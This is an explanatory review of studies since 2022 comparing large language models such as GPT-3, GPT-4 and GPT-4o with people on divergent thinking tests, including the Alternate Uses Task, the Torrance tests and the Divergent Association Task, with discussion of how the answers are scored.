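# Are large language models more creative than people on divergent thinking tests? The evidence since 2023

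## What do divergent thinking tests ask, and how are the answers scored?

Divergent thinking is the ability to produce many varied and original answers to an open question, such as what to do with a brick besides building a wall. Psychologists have tested people's divergent thinking for more than half a century, mostly to study creativity. Since 2023, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' scores with those of human volunteers.

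*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) tabulates eight published comparisons of language models and people, which reached different results. In some the models beat the average person, in others people beat the models, and in one they tied. Several also reported that a small group of highly creative people outperformed the models. These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the tests asked and how researchers scored the answers.

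### Where divergent thinking fits in creativity

Psychologists usually define creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both new and useful. For example, a brick makes a useful doorstop, but the idea is hardly new. Using it as a telephone would be new but useless. Grinding it into powder to colour paint is arguably both new and useful.

Producing such ideas takes both convergent and divergent thinking. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford drew this distinction, and researchers still use it. Convergent thinking seeks a single correct or best answer. A typical test item gives three words, such as sense, courtesy and place, and asks for a fourth that combines with each of them (common). Divergent thinking aims for many different answers. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) ties it to the early phase of creative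 work, when a person generates ideas before choosing the good ones. Divergent thinking tests barely measure the choosing, which relies largely on convergent thinking. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) treats divergent thinking as a sign of creative potential that is "far from synonymous with creativity".

### The tasks

The most common test is the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), in which people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) gave students two minutes each for a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band. *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking tasks* (Erwin, Tran and Koutstaal, 2022) gives the example of a shoe. Someone who thinks of it as an object with a hard, flat surface, rather than as clothing, may suggest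 using it as a hammer. The paper also recounts what people reported when they thought aloud during the test. Some searched their memories. Others started from a physical feature of the object, ran through broad categories such as weapons or transport, or imagined taking the object apart and using the pieces.

The instructions vary between studies. Olson and colleagues told students to list as many varied uses as they could. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, asked for uses of a fork and a rope and allowed three minutes. They told people that a few really good ideas were better than a lot of uncreative ones, and that the ideas could be silly or strange and did not have to be practical. Those instructions make the task mostly a test of novelty, with little weight on usefulness, the other half of creativity.

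The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, developed by the psychologist Paul Torrance, are a set of verbal and visual tasks. In one verbal task, people suggest improvements to a child's toy, such as a stuffed monkey. In another, known as Suppose, they imagine what would follow from an impossible event. Erwin and colleagues give the example of a fog that covers the Earth and leaves only people's feet visible. The Consequences Task has the same format, and some researchers use the two names interchangeably. Hubert and colleagues used two of its standard prompts, a world in which humans no longer need sleep and one in which they walk on their hands. Researchers seldom run the whole Torrance set. Domanti and colleagues list two human–machine comparisons that used only one Torrance task, so a "Torrance result" may not reflect the full set.

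People taking the Figural Interpretation Quest look at a coloured, irregular shape and write down what it could be. Erwin and colleagues describe a teal figure, wide at both ends and thin in the middle, that could be a wine glass, a vase, a shovel, or the head and shoulders of someone gazing into the distance. The students in their study gave as many interpretations as they could in 40 seconds. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), who compared people with ChatGPT in *Artificial Creativity?*, instead gave each person 30 seconds to write just two interpretations, as different from each other as possible. The test's developers have not published most of the shapes because they do not want test-takers to see them in advance.

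Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the newest and by far the shortest of the widely used verbal tests. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Proper nouns and technical terms are not allowed, and neither is looking around the room for ideas. In pilot runs, many people looked around and scored worse, since the things on a desk tend to be related. Most people finish in about a minute and a half. Because there is no object to reinterpret and no problem to solve, and a list of nouns cannot be useful or useless, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) places the DAT at the purely divergent end of the scale, with no convergent component.

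### Turning ideas into numbers

Researchers traditionally score a list of ideas on four qualities. Fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is the number of categories they span, originality is how uncommon they are, and elaboration is how detailed they are. For example, using a rubber band to tie plastic bags and to bundle wires counts as two ideas in one category, tying things together, while using it as an eraser and to grip bottles counts as two ideas in two categories.

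Scoring fluency and flexibility takes little more than careful counting. In Olson and colleagues' study, two raters scored the same answers separately, and their fluency scores correlated at 0.99 or higher. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.) Originality is harder to score. One traditional method is to count how often each idea occurs in the sample. Olson and colleagues gave no points for an answer that more than 10% of people produced, such as tying up hair with the rubber band. Answers from 3 to 10% of people earned one point, those from 1 to 3% earned two, and those from fewer than 1%, such as using the band as dental floss, earned three.

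Scoring answers by their rarity has two drawbacks. First, the score depends on who else took the test, and when. Using a paper clip to change a smartphone's SIM card was once a rare answer and is now among the most common. Second, the method rewards long lists, because the more ideas a person writes down, the more likely it is that one of them is unique. Psychologists call this fluency contamination, and it is a serious problem when comparing people with a language model that can easily generate a hundred ideas.

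The main alternative is to let people judge. Typically a few raters, often undergraduates with brief training, mark each answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). They get little guidance on what counts as creative beyond hints such as "uncommon", "remote" or "clever". When a study compares people with machines, the raters should also be blind, meaning they don't know which answers came from machines. Human raters can notice that an idea is nonsense, or funny, but they disagree and get tired. Grassini and Koivisto began with three blind raters, who marked each interpretation of a shape from 0 to 2. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the three reached only 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15 on the four shapes. After the researchers recruited eight more raters, the index rose to 0.70 and 0.75 for two of the shapes but reached only about 0.42 and 0.35 for the others. Agreement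 was better in a study by Erwin and colleagues, where two raters' originality scores correlated at 0.84 or higher on every task.

Semantic distance is a way to score answers without human raters. A program learns to represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, from the contexts in which the word appears across a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, their cosine similarity, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Semantic distance is one minus that number. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, Beaty and Johnson (2020) give the example of "hammer", which is close to "nail" and far from "tissue". To score an answer on the AUT, a program measures the distance between the object and the proposed use. To score flexibility on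 the shapes task, Grassini and Koivisto measured the distance between a person's two readings. The distance between "hair" and "wig" is 0.46, and the distance between "hair" and "boomerang" is 0.96.

The method is fast and always gives the same answer the same score. It works less well on phrases than on single words. Most versions ignore word order, so using a pen to "record a break" scores the same as using it to "break a record". The length of an answer also affects its score, which can bias comparisons between people and wordier language models.

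A more basic problem is that semantic distance measures only novelty. Beaty and Johnson describe an experiment in which some people had to give common answers, some creative answers and some random ones. Distance was smallest for the common answers, larger for the creative ones and largest for the random ones. Anyone who maximised distance on the AUT would therefore write gibberish. Orwig (2025) argues that researchers should stop assuming that each extra unit of distance adds the same amount of creativity, and looks for thresholds past which more distance no longer helps.

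The newest scorers are language models. Researchers train an existing model further on thousands of answers that people have already rated, so that it can predict the rating a person would give a new answer. The best known, OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence), scores each answer's originality from 1 to 5. According to Open Creativity Scoring, the website that hosts it, tests on more than 27,000 answers from nine studies produced correlations with human raters of up to 0.81, which is close to how well human raters agree with one another. Semantic distance did far worse in the same line of research, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.26. A correlation of 0.81 still leaves about a third of the variation in human ratings unexplained, and a scorer trained on human ratings also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

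The same website still offers its older semantic distance tool, which has caused some confusion. Domanti and colleagues list the study by Hubert and colleagues as using OCSAI, but Hubert and colleagues describe scoring their answers with the semantic distance tool. The two methods can rank the same ideas quite differently, so a reader comparing studies has to check which one the researchers used.

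### The DAT score

Semantic distance suits the DAT better than it suits the AUT, because every answer is a single word. Olson and colleagues compute the score as follows. They discard words that break the rules or do not appear in a standard dictionary, and keep the first seven valid ones. The three spare words are there to absorb typing errors and other slips. Seven words form 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). For each pair the program takes the semantic distance, using GloVe, a freely available set of word vectors built from billions of web pages. The score is the average of the 21 distances, multiplied by 100:

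DAT score = 100 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₁) ÷ 21, where each d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of one pair of words.

As a shortened example, suppose someone gives three words, which form three pairs with cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 (made-up figures). Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80. Their average is 0.80, and multiplying it by 100 gives a score of 80.

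The score can theoretically range from 0, for the same word repeated, to 200, but most people score between 65 and 90, the average is between 75 and 80, and hardly anyone passes 100. In examples from Olson and colleagues, "arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scores 50, "bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree" scores 78, and "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scores 95. People who score under 50 have often misunderstood the task and listed opposites, such as day and night. The distance between opposites is small because they occur in much the same contexts.

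DAT scores are calculated from a fixed set of vectors, not by comparison with the other people in the sample, so a score means roughly the same thing from one study to another. Everyone gives the same number of words, so nobody gains by writing more. Both features make the DAT convenient for testing machines. Its designers also list weaknesses, including that test-takers can raise their scores by deliberately picking rare words, which the ban on technical vocabulary only partly prevents.

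### What the scores reveal about people

Olson and colleagues tested the DAT on 8,914 people, made up of students in Melbourne and Montreal and a much larger group from 98 countries, recruited through an Australian broadcasting campaign. To check whether the DAT was related to another measure of creativity, they also gave the students the AUT. In the first group of 141 students, DAT scores correlated at 0.34 with flexibility on the AUT, 0.32 with originality and 0.22 with fluency. The correlations with flexibility and originality rose to about 0.5 when the researchers kept only the 57 students who had clearly followed the instructions and used no special strategy. In a second group of students, without this screening, the correlations were 0.35 for flexibility, 0.32 for originality and 0.30 for fluency.

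The correlation of 0.5 with hand screening means that the two measures share a quarter of their variation, while the 0.32 without it means that they share about a tenth. An automatic test is meant to avoid hand screening, so the lower figures are the better guide to how the DAT performs in ordinary use. In the large international sample, where people gave only one use for each of two objects, the correlation with rated originality fell to 0.13. Olson and colleagues attributed the drop to the shortened AUT, which measured originality less precisely. The DAT also correlated weakly with convergent thinking, at 0.22 and 0.23 with a task in which students had to find a word linking two others, such as "neck" for giraffe and scarf. Olson and colleagues claim only that the DAT agrees with the established creativity tests about as well as those tests agree with one another, which is not very closely.

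The DAT is more reliable than the AUT. When fifty people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73. For the AUT, repeated after a month and scored by human raters, the correlations range from 0.61 to 0.70. DAT scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 points. With a retest correlation of 0.73, this implies that a score from a single sitting is typically around 3 points away from the person's long-run average. That is precise enough for comparing large groups but rather poor for ranking individuals. Age, gender, country and the number of languages a person spoke together explained about 1% of the variation in DAT scores.

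Some evidence links scores on these tests to creative achievement. Children who scored high on the Torrance Tests reported more creative accomplishments as adults, and Beaty and Johnson cite a follow-up that still found the link after 50 years. They also cite several studies with moderate to large correlations between the AUT and achievement in the arts and sciences. The average is lower in a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis of many studies, reported by Haase and colleagues. Divergent thinking correlated at 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. No other individual trait in that analysis correlated more strongly, but a correlation of that size means the measures share only about 7% of their variation.

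Results also vary between samples. Erwin and colleagues asked 99 students in a design course to invent products for picnics or urban gardening, at the start of the course and again at the end. Originality on the Suppose task correlated at 0.64 with the originality of the students' product ideas at the start and 0.45 at the end. In an earlier study by the same group, the correlation was 0.13, not significantly different from zero. For the AUT, the correlations were 0.50 at the start of the course, 0.32 at the end, and 0.38 in the earlier study. Divergent thinking probably does contribute to creative work, but a single test can't show how much. In McGill University's announcement of the DAT, *Measuring creativity, one word at a time*, Jay Olson said that it "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity".

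All of these correlations come from people. They hold because whatever helps a person think of distant words or odd uses for a brick tends to go along with other abilities. A language model may produce the same words by quite different means. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that psychologists built these tests on assumptions about human minds, such as limits on memory, that may not apply to machines. So a model's high score shows that its answers are unusual by the test's measure, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that it has creative ability in general.

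### How a model takes the test, and how to measure its lead

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Temperature controls how often the procedure picks less likely tokens. Suppose a model is listing unrelated nouns and, at a temperature of 1, gives "ocean" a probability of 60%, "violin" 30% and "thimble" 10% as the next word. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. Each probability is raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. At the lowest temperature the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt yields nearly the same answer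 each time. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) calls this method greedy search. At ordinary settings each token is picked partly by chance, and one different word early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. Consistent with this, Haase and colleagues found that one model, given one prompt, produced answers ranging from below average to original.

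Researchers run the same model many times and treat each run as a participant. Hubert and colleagues opened 151 separate ChatGPT sessions to match their 151 people. The parallel is loose because the spread of scores among people reflects differences between individuals, while the spread among sessions reflects random sampling from one system. Sessions also have no memory of one another, so the model's most likely words can recur across many of them.

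This affects the effect size, the statistic most studies use to report which group scored higher and by how much. An effect size is the difference between two group averages, divided by their standard deviation. Cohen's d is the usual version, and Hedges' g is the same figure with a small correction for small samples. By convention, a d of 0.5 counts as a medium effect (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*). If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, a d of 0.5 puts the average member of the higher group above about 69% of the lower group.

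People's scores and models' scores often differ in spread. Suppose that people average 77 on the DAT with a standard deviation of 6, and that a model's sessions average 83 with a standard deviation of 3. The model's lead is 1.0 standard deviations if we use the spread among people, but nearly 1.3 if we use the pooled spread of both groups, which is about 4.7. The pooled effect size is larger because the model's scores vary less. An average can also mislead about the upper tail, the highest-scoring part of a distribution. In this example, a score of 89 is two standard deviations above the average for both groups, so people and the model's sessions pass it equally often, about once in 44 tries. People pass any higher score more often than the model does, even though the model's average is six points higher.

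## Do models beat the average person at finding unusual uses for objects?

Language models did not beat the average person on the AUT in 2022, but most studies since 2023 have found that they do at least as well. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the clearest early leads. Most of these studies were small, and some of the best-known figures come from only a handful of model answers.

### People were ahead in 2022

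Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic comparison in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*. They used answers from an earlier study, in which 42 students at the University of Amsterdam had two minutes per object to think of uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. They then gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the same three objects in 144 separate runs.

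One student's list of uses for a tin can included a mirror, wallpaper (if you stick enough cans next to each other) and a reminder of Andy Warhol. One of GPT-3's lists included a herb garden, a wind chime and a night light, which are more like typical craft projects. Two trained judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise without knowing its source. To hide the source, the researchers translated the Dutch answers into English and removed the numbering and stock phrases that would have identified GPT-3's answers. After they removed invalid answers, 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3 remained.

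The students' answers were more original, further from the object in semantic distance and, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance, more surprising. GPT-3's answers were more useful, and this gap was larger, at an estimated 0.55 compared with 0.17 for originality. In both groups, the judges tended to rate more original answers as less useful, with correlations of −0.56 for the students and −0.61 for GPT-3. So GPT-3 may have been no worse at the task overall, but its answers may have been more useful at the expense of originality, which the AUT rewards.

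The students got a single line of instruction, while GPT-3 got a longer prompt explaining that creative ideas strike people as clever, unusual or humorous. The researchers had also run trials beforehand to find the GPT-3 version, prompt wording and settings that worked best. These differences mostly helped GPT-3, which makes the students' lead more convincing. The sample is a bigger problem, because forty-two psychology students can't stand in for people in general. Some of the subtlety in their answers may also have been lost in translation.

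Stevenson and colleagues also tried other creativity tests on GPT-3 and got answers that seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. Such contamination is a reason to be careful with any familiar test. They still expected GPT-3 to catch up on the AUT eventually.

### A near tie in early 2023, then a lead for GPT-4

Less than a year later, for *Artificial muses*, Haase and Hanel (2023) gave the AUT to 100 working Americans in February 2023, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person had three minutes for each of five objects: pants, a ball, a tyre, a fork and a toothbrush. The researchers gave the same objects to five chatbots (ChatGPT, YouChat, Copy.ai, Studio and Alpa.ai), asking each what it could do with the object and then "What else?" up to three times. This wording did not ask for unusual or creative uses, so the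 results may understate the chatbots' ability.

The chatbots of the time were also unreliable. Alpa.ai could not come up with any uses for pants, and one chatbot replied that it was "not a big fan of the toothbrush". The researchers dropped such replies, as they did when people gave no proper answer.

Six raters, who did not know the source of the answers, scored them for originality from 1 to 5 and agreed closely with one another. Across the five objects, people averaged about 2.3 and the chatbots about 2.1. OCSAI, the automatic scorer trained on human ratings, also scored people higher, by 0.18. Neither gap was statistically significant, and Haase and Hanel concluded that the chatbots were as original as people.

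That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The human raters' scores put people ahead by 0.21 points with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with anything from a human lead of about half a point to a very small chatbot lead. Half a point is a large difference here, roughly that between an average person and someone in the top fifth. The study had only five chatbots, each with one set of answers per object, so the results vary a lot from object to object. The human raters scored the chatbots above people on the tyre and below them on the fork, while OCSAI's scores showed the reverse.

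GPT-4 came out in mid-March, after the raters had finished. Haase and Hanel added its answers but had only OCSAI score them, because the raters would probably have known that new answers came from a machine. GPT-4 ranked first among the six chatbots on every object except the ball, where it came second.

The study's most quoted figure, that 9.4% of people were more creative than GPT-4, comes from this step and is an average over the five objects. Out of 100 people, 29 beat the best chatbot on the ball, 13 on the toothbrush, 3 on the fork, 2 on the pants and none on the tyre. The best chatbot on the ball was not GPT-4. Before GPT-4 joined the comparison, the average by OCSAI's scores was about 34 people out of 100, so the new model made a large difference.

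Haase and Hanel gave each person the average score of all their ideas for an object, so the 9.4% are people whose lists were better than GPT-4's on the whole. Some of the others may have had a single idea that beat anything on GPT-4's list. GPT-4 had only one set of answers per object, and a second attempt could have moved the figure in either direction.

Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, fixed several of these problems. They asked 256 people aged 19 to 40, mostly from the UK and the US, for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Within a few weeks of GPT-4's release, they gave the same task to Copy.ai and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 11 sessions for each chatbot. People and chatbots got nearly the same instructions, to give creative ideas and put quality above quantity.

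The researchers gave the chatbots different instructions from the people to make the answers comparable. People typically wrote three ideas of one to three words each, such as "cat playhouse" for the box. To match this pattern, the researchers told the chatbots to use one to three words per idea and varied the number of ideas they asked for from one to six. The number matters because each extra idea lowered a list's average rating by about 0.09 points and raised the rating of its best idea by about 0.14. The researchers also deleted "DIY" from the answers because the chatbots used the term often and it inflated their semantic distance scores.

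Koivisto and Grassini scored the answers by semantic distance and by the ratings of six people who did not know that some of the answers came from a machine. For each method, they looked at the average of all the ideas and the best idea on each list. The table gives the scores averaged over the four objects, along with the highest-scoring chatbot session and the highest-scoring person.

| Score | Chatbot sessions, average | People, average | Top chatbot session | Top person |
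|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of all ideas (1–5) | 2.91 | 2.47 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| Rating of best idea (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.18 | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| Semantic distance of all ideas | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Semantic distance of best idea | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The chatbots had higher averages than people on all four measures. In human ratings, they led by about 0.9 standard deviations of the human scores on all ideas and about 0.8 on best ideas. In semantic distance, they led by roughly 0.7 and 0.6, respectively.

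GPT-4 accounted for most of the chatbots' lead in the ratings. It scored well above people and the other two chatbots, whose ratings did not differ significantly from people's, but its advantage disappeared on the pencil. GPT-4 did no better than the other chatbots on semantic distance, so the raters must have been responding to something that distance does not capture. Koivisto and Grassini give the example of "cat amusement park", GPT-4's suggestion for the box, which was rated higher than "cat playhouse". Ratings and semantic distance correlated at only about 0.5.

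Part of the average gap comes from people who did badly. In 7% of human attempts, even the best idea was rated below 2, meaning it was either an ordinary use or made no sense. No chatbot session scored that low. The researchers suggest that some people lost track of the goal, could not get past the obvious uses or weren't motivated. The chatbots still led when the researchers left out the weakest people, so low scorers don't explain the whole gap. People also had only 30 seconds per object.

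The study's title refers instead to the single best idea for each object. By semantic distance, a person had the highest score on three of the four objects, and Copy.ai had the highest on the pencil. By human ratings, a person again scored highest on three, but on the box GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 4.83, against 4.67 for the best person. That gap equals one extra point from one of the six raters.

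I would not lean too heavily on the title, though.

The table shows that a chatbot session received the highest average rating from human judges across all four objects. Presumably, different people had the best ideas for different objects, and nobody did that well on all four. With 256 people and 33 chatbot sessions, people also had far more chances to produce one outstanding idea. The study supports the conclusion that chatbots, particularly GPT-4, beat the average young adult on short answers under time pressure. It can't reliably rank the chatbots because it included only 11 sessions for each.

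### GPT-4 on wider sets of tests

Hubert and colleagues matched the human and machine samples more closely, with 151 people and 151 GPT-4 sessions. They asked each session for as many ideas as its paired person had given, about seven per object. They scored the answers only by semantic distance.

GPT-4 had a higher average score than people on all three tests. On the AUT, it scored 0.84 against people's 0.79 for the fork, and 0.79 against 0.68 for the rope. On the Consequences Task, it scored 0.71 against 0.67 for a world without sleep, and 0.73 against 0.67 for a world where people walk on their hands. The leads on these two tasks range from about 0.8 to 1.8 standard deviations of people's scores. The published statistical tests for the Consequences Task are identical to those for the AUT, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are the better guide. GPT-4 also led on the DAT,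 with 84.6 against 77.0, but it often repeated words across sessions. It gave "elephant" 98 times in 151 sessions, while people's most common word, "dog", came up 28 times.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4's typical answer was further in meaning from the object than a typical person's, but it is weaker evidence about originality. GPT-4's answers averaged about 15 words on the AUT and 39 on the Consequences Task, while people's averaged about 3 and 5. Unlike Koivisto and Grassini, Hubert and colleagues did not limit length, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from wordiness. Semantic distance also ignores usefulness, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could be "vastly inferior" to people's in feasibility or appropriateness.

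The choice of object also mattered about as much as who was answering. People scored as high on the fork as GPT-4 did on the rope.

Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) reported in *The originality of machines* that GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality on the verbal Torrance test. They ran the test eight times on GPT-4 and once on each of 24 undergraduates in business courses. The study used all six activities of the test, including one on unusual uses that is essentially the AUT, although Domanti and colleagues list the study as using a single Torrance task. Research assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand, and the company that scores the test marked them together with the students' answers, without knowing that any came from a machine. The company ranked all the results against those of 2,718 college-level students from across the US.

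All eight GPT-4 attempts reached the 99th percentile for fluency and originality and averaged the 97th for flexibility. The 24 students averaged the 61st percentile for fluency, the 59th for originality and the 57th for flexibility.

The fluency result means little because the students had a time limit, while GPT-4 was limited only by the test's cap on the number of answers. Because of fluency contamination, the originality result also reflects fluency, but only partly. On the activity that asks what would follow from an impossible event, the scorers counted 95% of GPT-4's answers as original, against 24% of the students', and a longer list doesn't by itself raise that percentage.

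GPT-4's weakest results were for flexibility. Its ideas did not cover significantly more categories than the students' in the tasks that involved guessing causes, guessing consequences or improving a product.

One advantage of the Torrance Tests over the AUT is that the test items are not public, so GPT-4 is less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers chose the test partly for this reason. But GPT-4 could not process images at the time, so they described the pictures in three of the activities in words, which made those activities somewhat different for GPT-4 than for the students.

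The study supports the claim that GPT-4 produced many ideas that are rare among American students. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was more original than the most original people, because the percentile scale stops at 99 and doesn't separate scores within the top 1%. The students' originality scores ranged from the 5th percentile to the 99th, so at least one student tied with GPT-4. Guzik said in the University of Montana's *UM Research* (2023) that some of the students had also performed in the top 1%.

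### What newer models did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and its competitors have since replaced all of the models in these studies, so the results above are mostly of historical interest. Newer comparisons are fewer than one might expect, and their results are mixed.

Haase and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers from the 2023 chatbot study, tested 14 models on the AUT in early March 2025, including OpenAI models and versions of Claude, Llama, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek. Every model beat the average person, a clearer result than the near tie of 2023, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did best. However, only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. GPT-4 also did worse than in earlier studies, so a score from any one study should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

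Domanti and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the same week and got a different result. They compared unusual uses for a shoe and a fork from 81 sessions in the ordinary chat interface with those from 81 psychology students. Two expert raters scored the answers for originality without knowing their source. GPT-4o averaged 1.99, just above the less creative half of the students (1.97) and well below the more creative half (2.11). On each participant's three best ideas, GPT-4o scored 2.25, the less creative half 2.00 and the more creative half 2.59.

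The researchers split the students into halves using the same originality scores they then compared, so any score close to the average would have fallen between the halves, as GPT-4o's did. Combining the halves gives the average student a score of about 2.04 for all ideas and about 2.3 for the three best. By that calculation, GPT-4o was roughly equal to the average student, or very slightly worse.

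GPT-4o also produced far more ideas, about 44 per session, compared with 12 for the less creative students and 19 for the more creative ones. Koivisto and Grassini found that long lists tend to have lower average scores, which may have hurt GPT-4o on the first measure. Having more ideas should have helped it on the second, because its three best came from a larger pool, but it still did no better than the average student. Psychology students may be more motivated than paid online participants, which could make them a tougher comparison group.

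*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared 481 sets of human answers for a brick and a knife with the same number from GPT-5-mini, the newest model in these comparisons. The human sets strayed considerably further from the common clusters of ideas. Human raters and an automatic scorer both rated the human answers furthest from GPT-5-mini's as no less original than the rest. So a model can have a high average score while leaving out many good ideas that people have.

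The table summarises the outcomes of the seven studies that compared scores directly.

| Study | People | Models | Outcome on the average | Outcome on the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues (2022) | 42 students | GPT-3, 144 runs | People more original, GPT-3 more useful | Not compared |
| Haase and Hanel (2023) | 100 online participants | Five chatbots, with GPT-4 added later | No significant difference for the five; GPT-4 above most people by machine scoring | Single ideas not compared; on average 9.4 people in 100 had a better list than the best chatbot |
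| Koivisto and Grassini (2023) | 256 online participants | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Copy.ai, 11 sessions each | Chatbots higher by both scoring methods | Chatbots' best ideas higher on average; a person had the top idea on three of four objects by each method |
| Guzik and colleagues (2023) | 24 students, plus national norms | GPT-4, 8 attempts | GPT-4 at the 99th percentile for originality, students at the 59th | Single ideas not compared; at least one student also reached the 99th percentile |
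| Hubert and colleagues (2024) | 151 online participants | GPT-4, 151 sessions | GPT-4 higher on all tasks | Not compared |
| Haase and colleagues (2025) | Human benchmark scores | 14 models | All models higher on the AUT | 0.28% of the models' answers reached the human top 10% |
| Domanti and colleagues (2026) | 81 students | GPT-4o, 81 sessions | GPT-4o about equal to the average student | Top three ideas about equal to the average student's and below the more creative half's |

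## Do models beat the average person at naming unrelated words?

The best models beat the average person on the DAT, the test of naming ten unrelated nouns, but many other models do not. GPT-4 scored well ahead in the first comparisons, in 2023. Two much larger studies then reached different conclusions. One found that GPT-4 scored above the average of 100,000 people. The other compared about 9,200 people with some 215,000 model answers and found similar averages, with people perhaps slightly ahead. Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of models.

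### GPT-4's early lead

In 2023 Cropley gave GPT-4 the DAT 102 times. Haase and colleagues, who later used the results for comparison, report that GPT-4's lists ranked on average at about the 83rd percentile of human scores, with a standard deviation of 14 percentile points. A list one standard deviation below that average would still have scored higher than more than two-thirds of people.

The same year, Chen and Ding compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and three smaller open models with 8,572 people. With greedy search, which removes randomness from word choice, GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of the people. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 80.8, a little above the human average. The other three scored lower, roughly in order of size.

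The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it describes more or less one list of words. Cropley collected 102 separate answers from GPT-4, which are a better guide to what it usually produced and put it at the 83rd percentile. Hubert and colleagues found an average score of 84.6 over 151 sessions, also well below the 89.1 behind the 96% figure.

Chen and Ding also had a program pick nouns at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and the random lists outscored most people and most of the models. A person who has just written "dog" tends to think of "cat" next and has to suppress it, while the program has no associations to suppress. A high DAT score therefore shows that the words on a list are far apart in meaning. Producing such a list usually takes people effort, but it may not for a machine.

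Random picks from a dictionary also turn up many rare words, whose vectors are less reliable because they are built from fewer examples. Chen and Ding measured how uncommon each list's words were and compared people and models at the same level of rarity. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo still beat the average person, but GPT-4 lost much of its advantage, so part of its score came from choosing less common words.

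The scoring may also favour language models, because the DAT's word vectors, GloVe, come from web text, as does much of what a language model learns. Chen and Ding rescored the lists with two other sets of vectors and got similar results, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.91. That rules out a quirk of GloVe, but not an advantage that comes from learning word meanings from text in general. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues argue that the models' success is still not trivial, because a model cannot look up the distance between two words and has to produce distant words from internal representations that differ from the scoring vectors.

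### GPT-4 against 100,000 people

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues took their human scores from visitors to the official DAT website, who had heard of it through news stories, social media or word of mouth. The sample of 100,000 was half men and half women, with a fifth in each of five age bands. Almost 80,000 lived in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

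Each model took the test 500 times, always in a new session, with instructions close to those people saw. The researchers threw out lists with fewer than ten words or fewer than seven valid ones, and scored the rest by the same rules for people and models.

The main comparison covered nine models. GPT-4 beat the average person by a statistically significant margin. Google's GeminiPro came second and was level with people. The other seven, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3, scored below the human average. GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4, although it was released later.

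The study's best-known finding is that models can outscore the average person, but only one of the nine models in the main comparison did. The title of the University of Toronto's news article about the study, *AI more creative than most*, fits GPT-4 but overstates how well the models did as a group. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues expanded the set to models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several of the leading ones reliably beat the average person.

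GPT-4 did best at the highest of three temperature settings, where it averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. If the human scores follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of about 6, GPT-4 led the average person by around 3.5 points.

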